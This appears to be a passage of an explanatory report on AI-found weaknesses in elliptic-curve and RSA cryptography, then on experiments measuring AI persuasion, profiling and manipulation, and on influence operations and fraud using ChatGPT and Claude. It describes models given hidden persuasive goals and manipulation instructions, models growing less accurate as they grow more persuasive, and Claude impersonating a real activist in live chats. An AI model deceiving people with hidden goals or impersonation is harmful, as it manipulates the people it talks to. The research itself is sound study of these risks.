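3. Where that isn't yet possible, use RSA with at least 3,072 bits, or P-384, for root certificates. These are the few certificates that a device trusts outright and uses to check all others. Some old equipment may still need 2,048-bit RSA.
4. Buy equipment with enough memory and processing power to change algorithms later, and plan to replace hardware that can't be updated.

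The NSA now allows pairing ML-KEM with an older cipher, reversing its earlier position. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, takes this as a sign of haste, because the pairing is already the most widely available post-quantum option.

The NSA was already pressing for a move to quantum-resistant encryption. At the start of October, the NSA (2026) had announced measures to protect national security systems from quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that those systems faced a 1 January deadline regardless. Matishak and Martin report that the wider federal deadlines come from an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026. Other organisations have set their own dates.

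| Systems | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Next deadline under the NSA's current rules | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Full migration, critical systems sooner | First half of 2027 |
| Google's recommendation | Migration to post-quantum standards | 2029 |
| High-value and high-impact US federal systems | Setting up keys | 2030 |
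| The same federal systems | Digital signatures | 2031 |
| Critical systems and high-value data in the UK | The most important migration work | 1 January 2031 |
| All US federal agencies | Full migration | 2035 |

Some of these dates will probably slip. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) gives the example of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address system so that users can detect forged addresses. Federal agencies had guidance, a pilot project and a deadline of December 2009. Almost seventeen years later, government scans still find federal domains without the signatures.

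### Harvest now, decrypt later

"Harvest now, decrypt later" means recording encrypted traffic now and decrypting it once an attack becomes practical. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this.

Suppose that an organisation's messages have to stay secret for 20 years, and an attack on its cipher becomes practical at the end of 2035. Everything it sent from 2016 onwards will still be sensitive then. If it changes ciphers at the end of 2030, an eavesdropper who recorded everything will be able to read 15 years of sensitive messages. If it changes at the end of 2027, the eavesdropper will be able to read 12 years of them, because each year of delay exposes another year of messages.

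The result depends heavily on how long a secret matters. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but that he would not much mind if someone read his Amazon purchase history by then. If the organisation in the example needed only two years of secrecy and switched at the end of 2030, none of its earlier secrets would still matter in 2035.

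Signatures carry a different risk. Recording them now gains an attacker little, because a forged signature is useless if every device has stopped trusting the old key. But a forger with a practical attack could immediately impersonate a website or sign a malicious software update. Hurst adds that installing a new root certificate doesn't protect a device that still trusts the old one, because the forger can keep using the old one. Signatures that verify firmware, the basic software inside a device, are especially hard to upgrade because the checking algorithm may be fixed in the hardware. The owner might then have to replace the device.

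### What the statements exclude and leave open

The weaknesses are probably in the older public-key systems, which include RSA and elliptic curves. The two companies have said that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. AES is also unlikely to be affected, because the recommended remedy is to switch to ML-KEM, which would not fix a weakness in AES. A connection that sets up its key with ML-KEM still encrypts the data with a symmetric cipher such as AES.

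The attack probably also runs on ordinary computers. Valsorda argues that a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies did not mention one. The NSA's wording supports this reading, since it placed the discoveries "alongside" its existing concerns about quantum computing.

Valsorda goes further and infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes P-256 by omission, the signature scheme built on Curve25519 by name, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about 256 bits. RSA is not on the list, and the larger curve P-384 is an accepted stopgap.

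Such a gap between the two sizes is plausible. If a new method halved both exponents, an attack on a 256-bit curve would take 2⁶⁴ operations and one on a 384-bit curve 2⁹⁶. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, the first attack would take 18 seconds and the second about 2,500 years.

Hurst thinks the list is weaker evidence than this. The NSA's guidance of May 2025 already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits, so the same choices would probably have appeared whether or not anyone had found an attack. Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm from each broad family, so an omitted algorithm isn't necessarily insecure. The objection is a good one, because a list that would look the same either way is weak evidence of whether an attack was found. The new parts of the guidance, such as the permission to pair ciphers, show urgency but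 don't identify which cipher prompted it.

Bellovin takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, but such progress is harder to rule out than he suggests. The formula for the number field sieve gives about 2¹³⁹ operations for a 3,072-bit key, compared with 2¹¹⁷ for a 2,048-bit one. If factoring became a trillion times faster at both sizes, the same machine would break a 2,048-bit key in under two days but need roughly 20,000 years for a 3,072-bit key. Even after such an advance, the NSA could still recommend 3,072 bits as a stopgap. Its tolerance of 2,048-bit keys in old equipment is better evidence against an advance that large, though it applies only to "certain instances".

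The warning from Prince, the only briefed person to point to a particular system, also contradicts the elliptic-curve theory. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that it pointed to RSA. Prince may have meant RSA as shorthand for older public-key encryption generally, and he soon deferred to the NSA's guidance.

| System | What the public statements indicate | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|---|
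| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | The companies say they are unaffected, and the NSA requires them | Not the source of the warning |
| AES | Nobody mentions it, and the remedy would not repair it | Very unlikely to be the source |
| P-256 and Curve25519 | The NSA tells operators to look for them, as its older policy implied | Leading suspects, but unconfirmed |
| P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA | The NSA accepts them as stopgaps | Probably no practical attack, though they may be weaker than before |
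| 2,048-bit RSA | The NSA tolerates it in some old equipment | Probably no cheap attack, but still open |

The agencies' tones differ partly because they were addressing different people. The three-agency statement was for the public, while the NSA's release was for people who guard secrets for decades and buy equipment that may run for twenty years. The British agency also urged action, but it pointed to its existing timetable and recommended a measured approach for most users. All these positions are compatible with an attack that works but is very expensive. Valsorda points out that denying an "immediate *and* widespread" threat does not rule out one that is immediate but within reach of only a few organisations.

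The companies' actions are more informative than their wording. Both moved their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and disruptive. This suggests that they expect trouble well before 2035. Their timetable doesn't show what an ordinary business should do, because both have unusually valuable secrets and would look foolish if they ignored their own warning.

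### Whether to publish

The case for secrecy is that if a company published a practical attack today, criminals could use it within days, while some users would need years to change ciphers. Naming the affected cipher would also help attackers, because they would know that it had a weakness and where to look. This matters more now that searching for a weakness can take few resources, as the attack on HAWK showed.

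The case for disclosure is that defenders can't judge a risk that nobody has named. They don't know whether to replace elliptic curves or RSA first, and without a work factor they can't tell whether a criminal gang could carry out the attack or only a large state could. A hospital with two security engineers may have to take them off a known software flaw to deal with an unknown mathematical one. Secrecy can also cause confusion, as the disagreement between Prince and Valsorda showed. Shostack called the NSA's guidelines "not very clear" and had to refer readers to four bloggers for an interpretation.

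Secrecy protects less over time because other people may find the same weakness. If, for illustration, the chance of that were 20% each year, the chance of the weakness staying secret would be 80% after one year, 41% after four and 13% after nine. On those figures, secrecy would probably protect a system that changes ciphers by the end of 2027, but probably not one that waits until 2035. The real rate is unknown, but two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that it isn't small.

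Anthropic and OpenAI could disclose more without publishing everything. Breaking a public test key, as Eric Lu did with RSA-260, would prove their claim without revealing the method, but it would identify the cipher and would be impossible if the attack still takes too much computation to run. They could also publish an estimate of how much computation the attack requires, or a date by which they will release the details. So far they have restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

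The government may extend the secrecy to the research itself. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for specialists who do sensitive work, a requirement to submit significant findings to the agency first, and limits on what commercial users can ask models to do. Google had reportedly stopped most of its cryptography research in November, Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and OpenAI had halted some work at the NSA's request. These reports also depend on unnamed sources. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA did not say whether it had asked for any pause.

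Officials reportedly fear that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. That is a reason to guard the results closely, but restricting the research itself is harder to defend. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts think controls would harm national security. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and GCHQ's experience in the 1970s supports it. If findings had to go to the NSA first, the agency, which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, could use an unpublished attack for spying until its targets replaced the old cipher. Such a rule would therefore need a deadline for telling everyone else.

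## Experiments on persuasion and psychological profiling

Only a few people can check the unpublished encryption findings, but psychologists publish their experiments, often with the data. These experiments can test the fear that someone will use AI and psychological knowledge to steer other people's behaviour. The fear assumes a chain of four abilities:

1. inferring someone's traits from their behaviour online;
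2. predicting what that person will choose;
3. writing a message that suits them;
4. holding a conversation that changes their mind, and then what they do.

The evidence is strongest for persuasion. In text conversations, leading models now change people's minds more than skilled humans do, mainly by supplying a lot of information. Giving the model a psychological profile of the person has usually helped only a little.

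### Inferring traits from online behaviour

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, most of whom had also taken a personality test. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked. They condensed each row into 100 numbers that captured which likes tend to go together, then fitted equations that predicted each trait from those numbers. They tested the equations on people left out of the fitting.

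The model distinguished gay men from straight men in 88% of cases. This means that if someone picks one man from each group at random, the model can tell which is which 88% of the time, not that 88% of its guesses about individual men are right. About 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. A model this good could be set to recognise roughly 80% of each group. Among 1,000 men, it would then flag as gay 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so only 15% of the flagged men would be gay. Such a list could still do great harm, and Kosinski and colleagues warned that even incorrect predictions could threaten someone's freedom or life.

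Personality is harder to predict. Psychologists often describe it with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlation between predicted and tested scores (1 is perfect prediction, 0 is none) was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and at most 0.30 for the other three. Some of the error comes from the tests, since people who took the openness test twice got scores that correlated at only 0.50. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that a later analysis, which pooled many studies, found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a finding that an algorithm given 300 of a person's likes judges their personality better than their spouse does. This is compatible with the modest correlations, because spouses'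 judgments are also imperfect.

A prediction that has a correlation of 0.4 with people's actual scores is useful to an advertiser with millions of customers but unreliable for any one of them. If scores follow a bell curve, it puts someone on the correct side of the average about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An advertiser who sent one message to predicted extraverts and another to predicted introverts would therefore send about 37% of people the wrong one.

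Language models seem to have made profiling easier more than they have improved its accuracy. Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of test scores to fit their equations. Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts without training the models on any scores, and the models' estimates of the five traits correlated with the people's own test results at 0.29 on average. A newer model that could read months of someone's private chats might do considerably better.

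### Predicting choices with Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to build a single model that predicts what people will do in almost any psychology experiment. They took Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices.

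The researchers turned each person's session into a plain-text transcript. In a typical task, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees the winnings each time. Given the transcript up to some point, Centaur predicts the next choice. Training counted only its errors on the human choices, so it learned to predict people's behaviour rather than the wording of the instructions.

In results published in *Nature* in 2025, Centaur outperformed the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks at predicting the choices of people it had not been trained on. Going by the published scores, it gave the option a person chose a probability of about 64% (as a geometric average), compared with about 57% for the specialised models. It also worked on tasks that the researchers had altered or set in a different story.

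*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism for how people think. Centaur would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that did not come from humans. This is a serious criticism of Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less for misuse, because a manipulator could use accurate predictions without understanding why they work.

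The kind of choice that Centaur predicts matters more, because a player's next pull on a slot machine is little help in predicting whether an argument on immigration will persuade a particular voter. A company could conceivably use such a model to test thousands of versions of a menu or an offer and keep the one most likely to steer customers, but the persuasion experiments described below did not work that way. The link between predicting choices and manipulating people is therefore plausible but mostly untested.

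### Tailored advertisements and messages

Cambridge Analytica sold tailoring, the third link, to politicians without good evidence that it worked. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for it. The researchers ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected people who liked pages associated with a trait. People who liked "Stargate", for instance, tended to be introverts.

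In the largest campaign, for a beauty retailer, some women saw an advertisement matched to their predicted extraversion or introversion, while others saw one matched to the opposite trait.

| Advertisement | People reached | Purchases | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the audience | 1,576,505 | 238 | 0.0151% |
| Mismatched | 1,553,488 | 152 | 0.0098% |

The matched advertisements sold 54% more per person reached, or about one extra purchase for every 19,000 people. Even that small gain can be worthwhile for a retailer. The advertisement written for extraverts cost £8.32 per purchase when extraverts saw it and £15.93 when introverts did.

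Matched advertisements also did better in the other two campaigns, which promoted phone games, but by smaller margins. In one, the tailored slogan was compared with a single standard slogan and may simply have been better written, although the researchers report a check that suggests this wasn't the whole explanation. In the other, one advertisement reached 29,277 people in the matching audience and 8,926 in the mismatched one, so Facebook's delivery system may have shown it to different kinds of people in each audience.

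Language models make it easy to write a separate message for each type of person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found across four studies with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reached a similar conclusion about political advertisements matched to personality. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found little evidence that customised messages did better than one generic message. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tailored messages keep an advantage even when people are warned about them.

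### Debates with and without personal data

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in conversation, where people can argue back. They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates and randomly assigned each participant a topic, such as school uniforms, and a side to argue. The opponent was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers also gave some opponents the other debater's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

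The study reports its results as *odds*, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without data (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the data, the odds were 22% higher with GPT-4, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human debaters given the same six facts were not clearly more persuasive than those without them.

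An 81% increase in the odds is a smaller increase in probability. A 50% chance corresponds to odds of 1, and raising these to 1.81 gives a chance of 1.81 ÷ 2.81, or about 64%. This matches the researchers' summary that, excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time.

The result became the main evidence that personal data makes AI models much more persuasive, but it is not very precise. Each type of opponent took part in only 150 debates, and the effect could have been chance on topics where people held strong opinions. The researchers also measured opinions only once after the debate, so they could not tell how long the effect lasted.

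### Seventy-seven thousand participants

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured the effect by comparison with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

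The size of the study let the researchers compare different ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
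| Telling the model to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |

Moral reframing and deep canvassing, the techniques that psychologists might have expected to work best, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

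The third row of the table matters most for misuse. At each turn, the second model scored at least 12 possible replies and picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly equal to the older version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems without a large company's safeguards. However, the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations, so a propagandist would need a comparable scoring model and a great many recorded conversations.

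Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, since they often already have an opinion of the candidates. Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards Trump. The shifts in Canada and Poland were closer to ten points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the models persuaded by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

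### Competing with expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five groups of people. The models and people tried to change participants' views on British policies in text conversations, and most of the human groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The effects are in percentage points, relative to a neutral chat.

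| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
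| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human was reliably better than the AI.

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. A debater typically wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, its lead over coached debating champions disappeared. This suggests that the gap would be smaller in spoken conversation, where listeners can't take in words that quickly, although the experiments did not test speech.

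A final experiment measured behaviour as well as opinions. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

### Why persuasive power and accuracy pull apart

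In both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it had to write like a human. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

A model can become more persuasive and less accurate at the same time. In 2025 the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive when told to use facts. It then made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. If the counts were exactly 25 and 10, the instruction to use facts would have doubled the number of accurate claims per conversation, from about 8 to 16, and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, from about 2 to 9.

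The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model asked for many facts probably runs out of good ones and adds weaker or invented ones, and readers give it credit for both. Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

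A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some of those tested in 2026 were more accurate on average than the humans. But a developer who trains a model only to change people's minds has little reason to expect it to stay truthful, because those people will not penalise its errors.

### Why personal data has helped less than many feared

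The results of the two main conversation studies seem to conflict. Salvi and colleagues found that giving GPT-4 six facts about a person made it much more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and colleagues, whose study was larger, tried three methods, including training models on participants' opinions, their reasons for them and nine other personal details, and found that none added more than one point.

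The larger study deserves more weight because its estimate is far more precise. The results may also differ because of how much the models could write. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to pick a single argument, and being told that its opponent was an unemployed graduate might have helped it pick well. A model that can write several paragraphs doesn't have to pick just one. This is a guess, but it fits Salvi and colleagues' observation that personal data did not change GPT-4's style but seemed to change which issues it raised.

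Three further reasons probably contribute. First, profiles are inaccurate. If a matched message helps as much as a mismatched one hurts, a profile that is right 63% of the time and wrong 37% gives only about a quarter of the benefit of a perfect one. Second, people may differ less than marketers assume in which arguments convince them, though Salvi and colleagues note that researchers still dispute this. Third, a conversation is already personalised without a profile, because people say what worries them and the model responds to it.

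The experiments tested only some kinds of profiling. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models political and demographic information but no personality scores. The experiments also left out the cases that worry people most, such as sales pitches that a model tailors to someone's recent bereavement or heavy debt. Knowing who is vulnerable may help a swindler choose victims even if it does little to make a political argument more persuasive.

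### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Nearly all these experiments measured persuasion, which can be honest. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to measure manipulation separately, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements, then took part in one of three conditions:

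- They read cards that favoured one side.
- They talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side but instructions not to deceive them.
- They talked to Gemini 3 Pro with the same goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios, and also gives the raw counts needed to turn them into percentages. Here is the calculation for people who began by preferring one fund and switched to the other, which the cards or the model had promoted:

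1. Of the 502 people who talked to the model with manipulative instructions, 327 switched and 175 did not. The odds were 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87.
2. Of the 435 people who read cards, 153 switched and 282 did not. The odds were 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54.
3. The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or 3.44 before rounding.
4. As percentages, 65% switched after talking to the model and 35% after reading the cards, a difference of 30 percentage points.

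The model made people 1.9 times as likely to switch as the cards did (65% against 35%), not 3.44 times, which is the ratio of the odds. For a rarer outcome, the same odds ratio would mean a much smaller difference in percentage points. If 1% of people had switched after reading the cards, an odds ratio of 3.44 would raise that to 3.4%, a difference of 2.4 points.

The table gives the share of people who switched sides in each condition.

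| Topic | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Most of the effect came from talking to the model, whether or not it had been instructed to manipulate people. In the policy conversations, those instructions raised the share of the model's messages that used a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the share of people who switched rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. The instructions did make a clear difference in conversations about food supplements, although participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful on that subject.

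Crude manipulation added little, which is partly reassuring. But a developer can't assume a model is harmless because it rarely uses manipulative language. The version with only a hidden goal swayed nearly as many people on money and politics, and hiding that goal was itself a form of deception.

The study used another language model to identify manipulative techniques, and this measure is imperfect. The model's labels matched experts' labels on 95% of clear examples, but matched human raters' labels on only 57% of difficult ones. The comparison with cards also does not separate the effect of one-sided arguments from the effect of having a chat at all. The funds and supplements were invented, so nobody suffered a real loss, and the researchers studied single conversations with strangers instead of long relationships.

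Behaviour changed less than belief. After talking to the manipulative version, 62% of people staked a small bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Donations to political causes rose from 12% to 15% and purchases of supplements from 10% to 11%, but either increase could be due to chance.

### Paid attention and fading effects

All the conversation experiments with paid volunteers share the problem that participants had agreed to take part. Outside a study, most people would close a chat window that tried to change their view on a topic such as high-speed rail. However, participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, and they still averaged seven.

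A campaign's effect on public opinion depends on how many voters give it their attention, as well as how far it moves each of them. In the 2026 experiments, a single conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes, moved opinions by 12.9 points among participants whom the researchers later recontacted. If a campaign could persuade 1% of voters to hold such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.13 points. A weaker message that reached half of all voters and moved each of them by one point would have nearly four times the effect.

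The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In 2026 the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

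Because its effect fades, a single conversation is most dangerous when the decision comes soon afterwards, as with a bank transfer or a vote the next day. Fading matters less when people talk to the same assistant or companion app every day, because the model can repeat its arguments. These experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which may matter more than the size of any single effect.

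Stated opinions are also an imperfect guide to action. The donation experiment is the best evidence that AI persuasion can change behaviour, but participants were donating from a £1 bonus they had only just received. Persuading someone to give away 21 pence of it is much easier than persuading them to give away their savings.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same abilities can correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, even among people who had held it firmly. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) takes the result as a sign that language models can have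 large, lasting effects on beliefs people consider important.

The model succeeded by making specific and mostly accurate claims. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of them and rated 99% true. Someone who believes that the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have a particular question about how steel melts that few of their friends can answer. The model could answer it patiently and without mockery. It personalised its responses using the reasons people gave rather than a guess about their personality.

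The durability is surprising, given that the effects on policy opinions fade. One possible reason is that people can recall a good answer to a factual question whenever the theory comes up, whereas an argument about railway spending competes with every argument they hear later.

None of this depends on the theory being false. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. In their own study, participants could barely tell an honest persuader from a dishonest one. Whether such a conversation leaves someone better informed depends mostly on the people who build the model and write its instructions.

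## Manipulation observed outside the laboratory

The people in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part, and researchers could compare them with a control group. Outside the laboratory, a manipulator must first find an audience, and observers usually see only part of what happens. An AI company can read what a propagandist asks its model to write, but it can't see how readers react. Police hear only from victims who realise they have been cheated and report it.

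### Influence campaigns

In October 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* explains that both campaigns hid behind fronts that seemed independent. The Russian campaign used a research centre and the Iranian one used invented journalists.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. The operators did produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The centre's employees in Latin America apparently believed that they were doing genuine research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that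 used ChatGPT*, reports that some of the operators' false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) traces the hoax that travelled furthest:

1. The operators said that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.
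2. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event.
3. A Polish outlet picked up the story.
4. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

OpenAI put this operation in Category 5 of a six-category scale of reach, higher than any it had disrupted before. The politician's response shows how far the story spread, but not whether anyone in Peru or Poland thought worse of Ukraine because of it. The hoax also started with a fake email address, which doesn't require AI. The operators' reports are unreliable evidence of their success because, as NPR notes, the operators took credit for events they had not caused.

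AI seems to have helped the Iranian campaign more. Between July 2025 and October 2026, its operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though nobody has reported how many of them read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago the people running such an operation would have found it much harder to write text that legitimate outlets would publish. This is his expert judgment, since nobody knows how many articles the same people could have placed without ChatGPT.

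Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. The company used the Breakout Scale, on which Category 1 means content stayed within one community on one platform. The table shows five of the nine.

| Operation | What it produced | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | Category 1 |
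| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Category 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Category 2 |
| Party propaganda in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category 3 |
| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for an FM radio station | Category 4 |

Producing more content did not reliably bring a larger audience. The French agency published in about 20 languages but got little visible response, while the radio station already had listeners. OpenAI similarly found that stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did.

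Anthropic says that it can no longer see an operation once the content goes live, and that it then relies on public research and other companies' data. Some of the available numbers are almost worthless. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes, but Anthropic could not verify them, and the platform's operators could order artificial views.

One operation, which Anthropic linked to an exiled opposition group called the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, resembled the conversation experiments. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know Claude was involved. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Nobody measured whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

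An AI company may see only part of a campaign's production. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use different companies' models for different parts of their work. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it is still an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

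### Fraud

Fraud is easier to measure because victims lose money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the American public, and its report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 1,008,597 complaints in total, with losses of nearly $21 billion. AI-related complaints therefore made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses.

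The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for complaints in general. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. These tend to take large sums from each victim even without AI, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a swindler can take.

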